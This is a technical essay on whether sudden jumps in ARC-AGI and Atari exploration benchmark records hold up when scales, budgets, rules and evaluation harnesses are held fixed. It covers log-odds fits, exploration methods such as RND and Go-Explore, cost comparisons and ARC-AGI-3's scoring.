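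That preview score persuaded people that something unusual had happened. The next-best model, GPT-5.1, had 17.6%, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* argues that readers should not confuse the gap with ordinary progress between models, because going from 0% to 15% had taken years. On the log-odds scale, though, the step from 17.6% to 45.1% is 1.3 units, smaller than the 1.9-unit climb from 3.0% to 17.6% since May. The same gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points near zero, so the first rise out of that region nearly always looks like a leap.

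The Algorithmic Bridge's argument is stronger if only single models count. Without Berman's and Poetiq's systems, the record went from 15.9% in July to 17.6% just before Gemini 3, a gain of 0.1 units in four months. It then rose by 3.2 units in the three months to mid-February. GPT-5 did not raise the record in August, when it scored 9.9%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. One straight line therefore describes the best systems of any kind but not the best single models. The systems that fill the gap also had very different costs per task.

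The line also doesn't fit the scores after February. It gives 99.5% for November 2026, but the record then was 95.8%. The log-odds rose by about 2 a year between mid-February and July, and the average rate from mid-February to November was nearly the same. Both rates are well under half the earlier one.

A ceiling below 100% would explain the slowdown. With the log-odds adjusted for a ceiling of 96%, a single line fitted to the same six records predicts 93%, 94%, 95% and 96% for the last four rows. The actual scores were 89.2%, 92.5%, 95.0% and 95.8%. The differences are all within chance error, so one S-curve with a ceiling can describe the whole history from May 2025.

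ARC-AGI-1 offers some evidence of a ceiling below 100%. In ARC Prize's table, ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from June to November 2026 scored exactly 98.5%, and none scored higher. The record on ARC-AGI-2 kept rising over the same months, so the systems were still getting better at this kind of puzzle. A few faulty or ambiguous items in ARC-AGI-1 would produce this pattern.

The case is weaker for ARC-AGI-2. The 96% ceiling is a guess that happens to straighten the line, and Chollet and colleagues report that at least two people solved each task. A handful of tasks much harder for machines than the rest would have the same effect as a ceiling for a while. A score clearly above 96% would rule out the ceiling but not this second explanation.

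### What zeros can hide

Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick both scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's results from June 2025. A score of zero has no finite log-odds, so no line on a log-odds plot can pass through those points.

A score of zero does set an upper limit on a system's true success rate. If the system fails all *n* tasks, that limit is roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 120 tasks it is 2.5%, so Grok 3 could have been almost as good as the previous month's record-holders, which scored 3.0%.

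The same rule supports the best argument that scores on the original ARC puzzles followed an ordinary S-curve. GPT-3 scored 0% on the 400 public evaluation tasks in 2020, which puts its true rate below 0.75% and its log-odds below −4.9. GPT-4o scored 9% on the same tasks in 2024, a log-odds of −2.3. Language models therefore improved by at least 2.6 units in about four years, or 0.6 a year, roughly three times as fast as the best-system curve rose between 2020 and 2023. The true rise could have been much larger, because a score of zero is compatible with any rate below the limit.

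The best score rose slowly to 33%, and Chollet and colleagues concluded from this that progress towards general intelligence "had stalled" during those years. The scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4o don't suggest that language models stalled on ARC. But GPT-4o may have seen some of the public puzzles in training, since it scored only 5% on the semi-private ones. One limit and one score are also not enough to show that the improvement was steady.

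### Replacing dates with ability

Plotting scores against time tests two assumptions at once: that task difficulties follow a logistic distribution, and that the best system's ability rises steadily. If the plot departs from an S-curve, at least one of them is false. Calendar time is a poor stand-in for ability because laboratories release models in bursts, competitions have deadlines, and a team may spend heavily on one benchmark for a season.

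Plotting each system's log-odds against an independent index of its ability, such as the one Ho and colleagues estimated from 38 benchmarks, can show where a bend comes from. If the points lie on a straight line, the benchmark responded to general ability in the ordinary way, and any bend over time came from general ability improving faster. If the bend remains, its cause is specific to the benchmark, such as a method that helps on ARC and little else, or an uneven spread of difficulty.

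A rough version of this comparison is evidence against the view that ARC-AGI-1 scores followed an ordinary S-curve. Ho and colleagues found that the index may have begun rising about twice as fast around April 2024. The slope on ARC-AGI-1 increased about fivefold, so general acceleration would explain less than half of the change. The comparison cannot be exact because the 2020 winner, a brute-force search program, could not take most of the 38 tests and has no position on the index.

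A cruder test uses scores on ARC-AGI-1 as the index for ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder gives both scores for GPT-5, and *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) gives the ARC-AGI-1 score for the Gemini 3 preview. The gap in the last column is the log-odds of the ARC-AGI-1 score, adjusted for a ceiling of 98.5%, minus the ordinary log-odds of the ARC-AGI-2 score.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gap in log-odds |
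|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 22.7% | 1.9% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | 9.9% | 2.9 |
| Beam 1.0 | October 2026 | 74.0% | 23.5% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | November 2025 | 87.5% | 45.1% | 2.3 |
| Land's solver | February 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 2.1 |

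If ARC-AGI-2 were a harder version of the same test, the gap would be constant. It shrinks only from 2.9 to 2.1 as the ARC-AGI-2 score rises from 10% to over 90%. The dates make little difference. DeepSeek's model, for example, has the same pair of scores as Land's solver from seven months earlier. Some systems fit less well, with a gap of 3.1 for o3 at its high setting and only 1.4 for Grok 4.6. Still, there is no sign of a threshold specific to ARC-AGI-2. Its scores rose about as fast as expected from systems that were getting better at ARC puzzles in general.

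However, this comparison is nearly circular as evidence about general ability. The two sets share a format and an author, so anything that helps with coloured grids, including practice on similar puzzles, raises both scores together and keeps the gap constant. A broad index has a milder version of the same problem if it includes ARC. A jump on ARC would then raise the index values of the systems that jumped, which stretches the horizontal axis where the curve is steep and makes the jump look more gradual. This effect is large for a model with only three test scores and small for one with dozens.

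Researchers can avoid this by re-estimating the index without ARC and its close relatives. Even then, a straight line would be weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues assumed a logistic curve for every benchmark, which favours straight lines. A bend that appeared despite this assumption would be more informative.

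## Do the Atari jumps remain when the rules are held fixed?

Random play almost never earns a point in the Atari games Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps, and a player may need hundreds of precise moves to get from one reward to the next. Pitfall has 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms, and many ordinary moves lose the player a few points. Programs learned from these penalties to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

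Record scores on both games stayed low for years and then rose steeply. The programs behind the rises explored in new ways, but some also trained for much longer, and the most successful one trained under easier rules.

### The published scores

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) lists the scores of 25 earlier programs that learned without human demonstrations. The table adds dates to the most important ones.

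| Date | Program | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | SARSA | 259 | no score listed |
| 2015 | DQN | 0 | −286 |
| June 2016 | DQN-CTS (DQN with a count-based bonus) | 3,705 | 0 |
| October 2018 | RND (random network distillation) | 11,347 | −3 |
| 2019 | Go-Explore | 43,763 | found no reward |
| 2019 | Go-Explore with domain knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| | Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |
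| | Human expert | 34,900 | 47,821 |

DQN was the neural-network program that had learned to play many other Atari games well. Domain knowledge means facts about the game that the programmers supplied, such as which room the character is in.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the record of 3,705 stood for more than two years. Researchers kept trying, and eleven programs from later papers scored lower, though several of these were general-purpose programs not designed for hard exploration. RND was the first program in the table to beat the average human, and Go-Explore was the first to beat the expert.

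The size of RND's jump depends on which run is counted. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 8,152 in its main comparison and 10,070 in its largest experiment, both below the 11,347 in the table. The record therefore grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1.

The long run of zero scores on Pitfall depends on which programs are counted. Ecoffet and colleagues left out programs tested on a fully predictable version of the game, one of which had scored 15,000. They listed separately the programs that learned from human demonstrations, the best of which had scored 76,813, more than Go-Explore. If every program counted, Go-Explore would not have set a record on Pitfall. Without domain knowledge, it would not have set one on Montezuma's Revenge either, because a program trained on a single human demonstration had a best score of 74,500.

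### Points, logarithms and rooms

The shape of the Montezuma's Revenge curve depends on the axis, even when the programs are the same. The next table gives the height of each record on two charts that both end at one million points. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the logarithmic chart starts at 100, which is an arbitrary choice.

| Program | Score | Height on a linear chart | Height on a logarithmic chart |
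|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 259 | 0.03% | 10% |
| DQN-CTS | 3,705 | 0.4% | 39% |
| RND | 11,347 | 1.1% | 51% |
| Go-Explore | 43,763 | 4.4% | 66% |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge | 666,474 | 67% | 96% |

The linear chart shows a flat line and one enormous jump in 2019. The logarithmic chart shows a large step in 2016, a stall of over two years, and another steep climb in 2018 and 2019. The 2016 step, a factor of 14, is about as tall as the step that domain knowledge added, a factor of 15. Pitfall's scores can't be plotted on a logarithmic chart because every record before 2019 was zero or less. The log-odds scale does not work for Montezuma's Revenge because the game has no maximum score.

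The number of rooms reached is arguably a better measure of exploration than points. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, reported that DQN-CTS consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues' best program often found 22. The two papers may count rooms slightly differently, but by this measure the first level was almost fully explored before Go-Explore existed.

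Go-Explore's jump is small when measured by rooms but large when measured by finished levels. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens only one door. To finish, the player has to leave two easy doors shut, and give up the points for opening them, to save keys for the last two. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, RND completed the level in about 10% of its runs, while Go-Explore's final programs completed it 99.8% of the time.

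### How the three methods explore

*Count-based bonuses* reward a program for reaching situations it has rarely visited. If the program has visited a situation *N* times, it gets a bonus proportional to 1/√*N* on top of the game's own points. On Atari a situation is a whole screen, and exactly the same screen hardly ever appears twice, so nearly every count would be zero.

Bellemare and colleagues therefore estimated a pseudo-count. They trained a simple statistical model to assign a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has seen that screen once more. The pseudo-count is

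$$\hat N=\frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If viewing a screen once raises its probability from 0.0100 to 0.0200, the screen is unfamiliar and its pseudo-count is about 1. The pseudo-count is about 99 if the probability rises only to 0.0101. The bonus was 0.05/√(*N̂* + 0.01), so it is ten times larger for the unfamiliar screen. Viewing one screen also raises the pseudo-counts of similar screens, so a room does not count as new each time an enemy moves by a pixel.

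*Prediction bonuses* reward the program for surprise instead. In the simplest version, the program predicts the next screen and gets a bonus when the prediction is wrong. But some events stay unpredictable however often they occur. Burda and colleagues watched one such program move back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions randomly repeated its moves, so it could never predict which side of the boundary its next step would leave it on, and the bonus never ran out.

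Random network distillation avoids this problem with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second is trained to produce the same numbers for the screens the program has visited. Its error, which serves as the bonus, is small on familiar screens and large on new ones. The first network always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so the second can learn to match them.

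Burda and colleagues combined this bonus with other techniques. They estimated future points and future bonuses separately, and extended the bonus estimate past the end of a game so that the program would lose less by dying while trying something new. They also made the program value distant points more. Programs of this kind usually discount a reward by 1% for every step of delay, which leaves 5% of the value of a reward 300 steps away. With a discount of 0.1% per step, 74% remains.

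*Go-Explore* begins by explaining why bonuses fail. Suppose a game starts between two mazes. A program explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and uses up the bonuses there. The route back to the unexplored half of the west maze no longer gives a bonus, and the program has probably forgotten it. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem detachment.

The other problem they identify is derailment, in which a program tries to return to a promising place but keeps making random moves on the way. If a route takes 200 exact moves and each move has a 1% chance of being random, the program has only about a 13% chance of completing the route without a random move.

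Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached. It repeats these steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for places that it has seen or chosen less often.
2. Go straight back there by loading a saved state of the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console.
3. Make random moves for 100 steps, repeating the previous move 95% of the time.
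4. Shrink every screen along the way to 11 by 8 grey pixels, so that similar screens count as one place.
5. Save each new place with the moves that led to it, and replace an old route if the new one scores more or is shorter for the same score.

This phase uses no neural network and produces a list of moves that works only if the game responds identically every time. In a second phase, a network learns to play well despite random disturbances. It starts near the end of a saved route and practises until it scores at least as much as the route did. Its starting point then moves back a little, and the process repeats until it can play from the beginning.

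The version with domain knowledge groups the places in its archive by the character's position and room instead of by shrunken images of the screen. For Montezuma's Revenge, it also uses the level and the keys the character holds. The final network still plays from the pixels alone.

### Old and new bonuses on the same budget

The 2016 jump holds up well. Bellemare and colleagues trained the same program with and without the bonus, and the version without it missed most of the rooms. Extra training does not explain the jump. The program with the bonus went through 15 rooms within 50 million frames (a frame is one screen image, and the game shows 60 a second), and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half as many as DQN had used.

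In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) then ran a comparison under the same rules, which was missing from the published curve. They built every exploration method on the same base program, Rainbow, and trained each for 200 million frames. They used sticky actions, tuned nearly all the methods on Montezuma's Revenge and averaged five runs of each.

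The 2016 pseudo-count bonus reached about 5,000 points, matching the newer bonuses, including RND's. Simple random exploration, in which the program usually makes its best-known move and occasionally a random one, did poorly. So with the rules held fixed, using a bonus still helped, but the 2018 bonus no longer beat the 2016 one.

The old bonus also scored higher than in its original paper, where it averaged 3,705 points. Ali Taïga and colleagues credit the stronger base program. Most other methods in their test reliably reached 2,500 points, including one that only adds noise to the network's weights and gives no bonus for novelty. Programs first got well beyond the first room with a bonus, but later base programs could make much of the same progress without one.

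They note that they tested only RND's bonus, without the companion techniques that Burda and colleagues had found critical. Their setup also discounted rewards by 1% per step, while Burda and colleagues had found that a gentler discount greatly improved the score. They trained for 200 million frames, about a tenth of RND's normal training. The experiment shows that RND's measure of novelty was no better than the old one over a short training run, but not how the complete RND program compares with the old bonus over a long one.

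Burda and colleagues' experiments fill part of this gap. With sticky actions throughout and usually about 2 billion frames, their base program scored 2,497 without a bonus and 8,152 with RND. With a bonus for failing to predict the next screen, it scored only 400, which was worse than having no bonus. They did not test the pseudo-count bonus with the same techniques and number of frames, which would have separated the effect of RND's bonus from the effects of the rest of the setup.

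More training alone brought modest gains. RND averaged 7,570 points after 1.6 billion frames with 32 copies of the game running in parallel, and 10,070 after 16 billion frames with 1,024 copies. Base programs without special exploration had also reached around 2,500 points in training runs of up to 22 billion frames. Even random play finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, which helps explain those scores.

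The 2018 jump therefore most likely came from a combination of longer training and the other methods used with RND. RND's particular way of measuring novelty probably contributed little. Changes in the test rules do not explain the jump, because RND trained and played with sticky actions.

Progress on Montezuma's Revenge is also weak evidence of progress in exploration generally. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that simple random exploration did about as well as the bonuses on five of six hard-exploration games, and clearly better on Gravitar, a space shooter. Researchers had labelled these games hard because DQN failed on them, and a stronger base program may have improved on them without better exploration. On easier games, the pseudo-count bonus usually lowered the score, probably because it drew the program away from scoring points.

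### Exploring a game that can be rewound

Go-Explore's jump in 2019 is harder to compare because its first phase ran the game without randomness and could load any saved moment directly. The other programs had to play from the start each time, and most dealt with randomness throughout training. Ecoffet and colleagues estimated how many frames the first phase would have taken if Go-Explore had replayed each route from the beginning.

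| Goal | Frames with resets | Frames with replays |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, level 1 | 640 million | 33 billion |
| Montezuma's Revenge, level 1, with domain knowledge | 58 million | 1.5 billion |
| Montezuma's Revenge, level 3, with domain knowledge | 173 million | 12 billion |
| Pitfall, 47,534 points, with domain knowledge | 794 million | 101 billion |

Resets reduced the amount of gameplay needed by a factor of between 26 and 127. Without them, finishing the first level without domain knowledge would have taken about twice the most gameplay used for RND. The replay figures are still based on a game without sticky actions.

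Even with resets, a complete attempt would take roughly 25 billion frames, about 1.5 times as many as RND's largest experiment and over 100 times as many as Ali Taïga and colleagues allowed. Only 57% of the first-phase runs finished level 1, and the second phase needed ten successful routes, so the first phase would take about 18 runs of 1.2 billion frames each. The second phase added 4.35 billion frames.

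Researchers disagreed about whether such training should count. Ecoffet and colleagues defend their method by noting that engineers usually train robots in simulators, because real robots are slow and break. A simulator can be predictable and rewindable, and they argue that how the designers found the solution does not matter if the finished robot works reliably in an unpredictable world. They accept that other problems have no simulator, and they propose separate benchmarks for the two situations. They claim their records only for the kind that requires randomness during testing.

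The counterargument is that benchmark scores should be compared only when they were obtained under the same rules. RND followed Machado and colleagues' rule for sticky actions in training, and Go-Explore's first phase did not. Training in a predictable environment can also produce solutions that depend on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to run across a busy highway because the cars' positions are predictable, and never searches for the bridge.

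Both arguments have merit, and separate benchmarks are a sensible answer. RND's score of 11,347 and Go-Explore's 43,763 then belong on different curves, because the two programs faced different problems.

Two years later, in *First return, then explore*, the same team (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) tried to do without resets. They trained a network to reach any place in the archive by following the best known sequence of places leading there. The network had to handle randomness during training, and it could help with exploration once it arrived. The team also improved the original version, so the paper has three results for each game.

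| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Resets, no domain knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Resets and domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| No resets, with domain knowledge | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Without resets, scores were 94% lower on Montezuma's Revenge and 80% lower on Pitfall. The Montezuma's Revenge score was still more than eight times the best earlier score under sticky actions, and the Pitfall score was well above the human average. Remembering places and returning to them therefore works even when the game can't be rewound.

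Ecoffet and colleagues tested the version of Go-Explore without resets only with domain knowledge, so no test matched RND's conditions, which included neither. These results therefore don't show how much of the 97,728 came from the facts programmers supplied. An experiment with a simulated robot arm suggests that such facts are not enough by themselves. A count-based bonus with the same domain knowledge found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used, but Go-Explore also had resets in that experiment.

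On Pitfall, rising from zero required resets or domain knowledge, and in 2019 it required both. The 2019 version without domain knowledge visited 22 rooms and found no treasure, probably because many of Pitfall's rooms look alike and shrinking the screens merged them. The 2021 version adjusted the shrinking automatically during play and scored 6,954, slightly above the average human score. So part of the apparent need for domain knowledge came from a poor method of sorting screens.

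Agent57, a program from 2020, beat the usual human scores on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, but Ecoffet and colleagues excluded its scores from the record because its developers had tested it in mostly predictable games. The exclusion is consistent with their view that randomness matters in testing, although critics had objected to the team's own use of predictable games in training.

### The effect of the time limit

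The largest score in the 2019 table, 666,474, is high in large part because the game is long. The levels of Montezuma's Revenge are nearly identical from the third one on. Ecoffet and colleagues trained their programs on routes through the first three levels, and the programs then completed about 50 levels on average by repeating what they had learned. In many games, the character was still alive when time ran out.

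That limit was 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours. Burda and colleagues stopped RND's games after 18,000 frames, or five minutes. The program with domain knowledge would score at least 30,000 in five minutes at its average rate of points per frame, and about 52,000 at the rate of its best run. By this rough estimate, it would score about three to five times as much as RND under RND's limit, rather than 59 times as much. RND would probably have gained little from a longer game, because it rarely got past the first level.

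The limit matters less for the version without domain knowledge, because only one of its five programs reliably finished the second level, though all five finished the first. For the version with domain knowledge, the long games also show real skill, since a program that can repeat a level dozens of times without dying has learned to play it reliably. In a run without a limit, one program completed 1,441 levels and scored 18 million points, far above the human record of 1.2 million. But that score reflects endurance more than exploration, and researchers had chosen the game to test exploration.

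Bugs also inflate scores. In 51 of the 57 first-phase runs that finished level 1 without domain knowledge, the highest-scoring route used a bug that keeps the character in a treasure room where valuable gems continue to appear. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before the second phase.

### The games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both games, but many recent experiments involve too little training to compare with the old record curve. The programs that beat the human expert used billions of frames. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards a program for improving its predictions instead of for making errors, and reports meaningful scores on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. It describes the game as one on which most bonus methods fail to score at all. With this little training, scores are often back at zero, as they were at the start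 of the curve.

Some recent papers also still use domain knowledge. *TopoExplore* (2026) reads the character's room and position from the console's memory, as well as the level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge, and reuses several of Go-Explore's settings. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests only in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where fetching the key and opening a door earn at most 400 points, a small fraction of the 2016 record.

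A search method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) found another bug in Montezuma's Revenge. If the character jumps from a rope to the platform of a rolling skull while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so a program can collect the reward forever without exploring further. The researchers had to detect such cases and discard them.

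Another approach is to shorten the search. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a program learns reusable skills, each lasting many moves. With skills learned in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it reaches the key in a handful of decisions instead of about 70, so it needs to make far fewer correct choices in a row. In rooms it has never visited, it uses the same skills to move along ropes and get past skulls without further training.

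## Do the ARC jumps remain when budget, harness and training data are held fixed?

Nobody has compared the ARC systems the way Ali Taïga and colleagues compared Atari methods, with every method built on the same base program and trained for the same time. The published scores still allow partial checks, because some systems had the same spending limit and testers ran some models with two harnesses.

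### What the same money buys

ARC Prize 2024 had two tracks with very different budgets but similar top scores. A competition entry could run for up to 12 hours on one graphics card, about $10 of computing, and the best scored 55.5%. Entrants on the public leaderboard could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, and the best scored 53.6%. Chollet and colleagues concluded that better algorithms matter a lot and that beating ARC may not take massive computing.

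The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The tracks used different sets of 100 hidden tasks, and a score around 55% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points. The two leaders also used different systems, so the scores don't show how either would have scored with the other's budget. MindsAI, which scored the 55.5%, had trained its system beforehand on the public evaluation tasks and on artificial puzzles, and the $10 didn't cover that training.

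OpenAI's o3-preview allows a cleaner comparison because it was tested on the same semi-private tasks as Jeremy Berman's 53.6% system. It scored 87.5%, about 34 points higher. It gained 22 of those points within the leaderboard's spending limit and the other 12 by going far beyond it. In log-odds, the two gains are closer, at 1.0 and 0.8.

Vahdati and colleagues put the cost of o3 at $4,500 per task. That would be $450,000 for 100 tasks, so the figure must be for the larger run. The o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 scored at most 60.8%, only 7 points higher than Berman's system the year before. It scored 27 points lower than o3-preview, which may be due to a smaller budget, the change of model or both.

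Costs then fell quickly. About a year after o3-preview, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task, which Vahdati and colleagues describe as a 390-fold improvement in efficiency. They add that most of the improvement comes from running fewer attempts in parallel. The expensive o3-preview run made 1,024 attempts at each task, but scored only 12 points higher than a cheaper o3-preview run that used about 1/172 of the compute. If cost is proportional to compute, the cheaper run cost about $26 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher than that run at a little under half the cost.

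A chart restricted to runs under $10,000 would therefore go from 53.6% to 75.7% in December 2024 and reach 90% about a year later. The jump survives, but it is smaller and some of it arrives later. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% for $1.88 per task. (A fixed price is not quite a fixed amount of computing, since the same computing gets cheaper over time.)

The gap between cheap and expensive systems looks much wider on ARC-AGI-2. The 2025 competition again limited compute, and the winner, Nvidia's NVARC team, scored 24%. Three months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at 68 times the cost. Chollet and colleagues and Vahdati and colleagues report results between these two.

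| System | When | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | November 2025 | $0.20 | 24% | −1.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | $0.81 | 31% | −0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | $2.20 | 37.6% | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | December 2025 | $31 | 54% | +0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | $13.62 | 84.6% | +1.70 |

The four systems from 2025 lie almost exactly on a line, with each tenfold increase in cost adding 0.6 to the log-odds of the score. At Deep Think's price, the line predicts a score of 49%. By this estimate, the higher budget accounts for about 25 of the 61 percentage points between NVARC and Deep Think, and a better system accounts for the other 36.

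It is partly luck that four unrelated systems fall so neatly on a line, and NVARC was tested on the private set while the others were tested on the semi-private one. The two rows for Gemini 3 Pro are better evidence because the underlying model is the same. Spending 38 times as much, with Poetiq's harness, raised its score from 31% to 54%, again about 0.6 logits for each tenfold increase in spending. Money did make a difference on ARC-AGI-2, but it can't explain why Deep Think then scored 30 points more for less than half the price.

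Vahdati and colleagues argue that leading models narrowed the gap between the two ARC versions only by spending several orders of magnitude more. Their own figures for Deep Think don't fit this, because it cost $7.17 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and $13.62 on ARC-AGI-2, less than twice as much. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average human solving times of about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 seconds for the second. The competition entries did fall far behind, but the competition rules excluded commercial models as well as large budgets.

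### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The effect of the harness is easiest to measure on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trial and error. ARC Prize made 135 games. It published 25, uses 55 hidden ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

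Finishing a level is not enough for full marks. The score also depends on how many actions the system took compared with people who were playing for the first time. Thinking is free in this respect, because only moves in the game count. If a system takes *a* actions on a level and the human baseline is *h*, its score for the level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline is the upper median among the human testers who finished the level, so the third-best out of four or five. The cap stops a system that finds a shortcut from making up for failures elsewhere. (The text of the paper gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but the printed equation squares the capped ratio, which would allow 132%.)

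| Actions, as a multiple of the human baseline | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the level | 4% | 6% | 11% | 25% | 44% | 100% |

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it finished, so a system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

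These rules make low scores even lower. A system that finished every level of every game but always took five times as many actions as people would score only 4%. The best score at launch, 0.50%, is about what a system would get for finishing the first level of four of the 55 games at human speed and no other levels.

ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most about 4%. But the levels must be played in order, so a model that runs out of actions on level 2 cannot attempt the last three levels, which carry 12/15 of the marks.

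This makes ARC-AGI-3 a good candidate for a jump produced by the scoring rule. If models had gradually become more efficient, going from five times as many actions as people to twice as many would have raised the score for a level by 21 points, and going from twice as many to the same number would have added another 75. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play it about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games while still needing far more actions than people.

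The five-times limit hides the slowest solutions, so the pattern may be a little less clear than it looks. Still, GPT-6 Astra could have finished many levels with two to five times as many actions as the human count, and it rarely did. In one run, it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The number of games a model understood therefore probably affected its score more than the squared penalty did.

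### From 0.5% to 62.7% with one harness

For its official scores, ARC Prize uses a simple harness that is the same for every company's models. These are the records with it in 2026:

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| About June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

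The first entry depends on a change in the scoring rule. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores published at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten testers and a level could earn no more than 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. ARC Prize then adopted the easier median baseline and the higher cap, which doubled Opus's score and moved it into first place. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier formula should not lower a score, so something else probably changed too.

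The harness also changed somewhat. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote the standard instructions to explicitly invite the model to carry information from one turn to the next. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because this would have cost about $40,000. Some of the rise from 0.50% to 1.5% may therefore come from better instructions.

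The rise from 1.5% to 62.7% is much harder to attribute to measurement. In July, just after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 20 times as high as GPT-5.5, Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, and predicted that systems would master the test by the end of the year. The official records leave out the scores of about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models mentioned in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. These scores make the step to 30% look less abrupt.

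Spending rose. Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 testing limit, and Astra's six runs with the standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000 each. But the cheapest of those six runs had the highest score, and the most expensive had one of the lowest. Every turn costs money, and a model that understands a game early needs fewer turns, so a high cost can indicate that the model played poorly.

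### What the model is allowed to remember

The same model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The difference is in what the model keeps between turns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the standard harness as carrying forward notes the model selects. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, using features the model's developer built for its own products.

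OpenAI found in July that changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to a sixth. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting messages.

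OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later confirmed a large effect:

| Astra's reasoning setting | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with the adapter beats its best standard score by 34 points even with the reasoning setting off. This weakens the view that long reasoning at test time causes high ARC scores, but does not refute it. Astra can still work through a game step by step in its visible replies, and it may have learned in training to plan in ways that the setting does not switch off.

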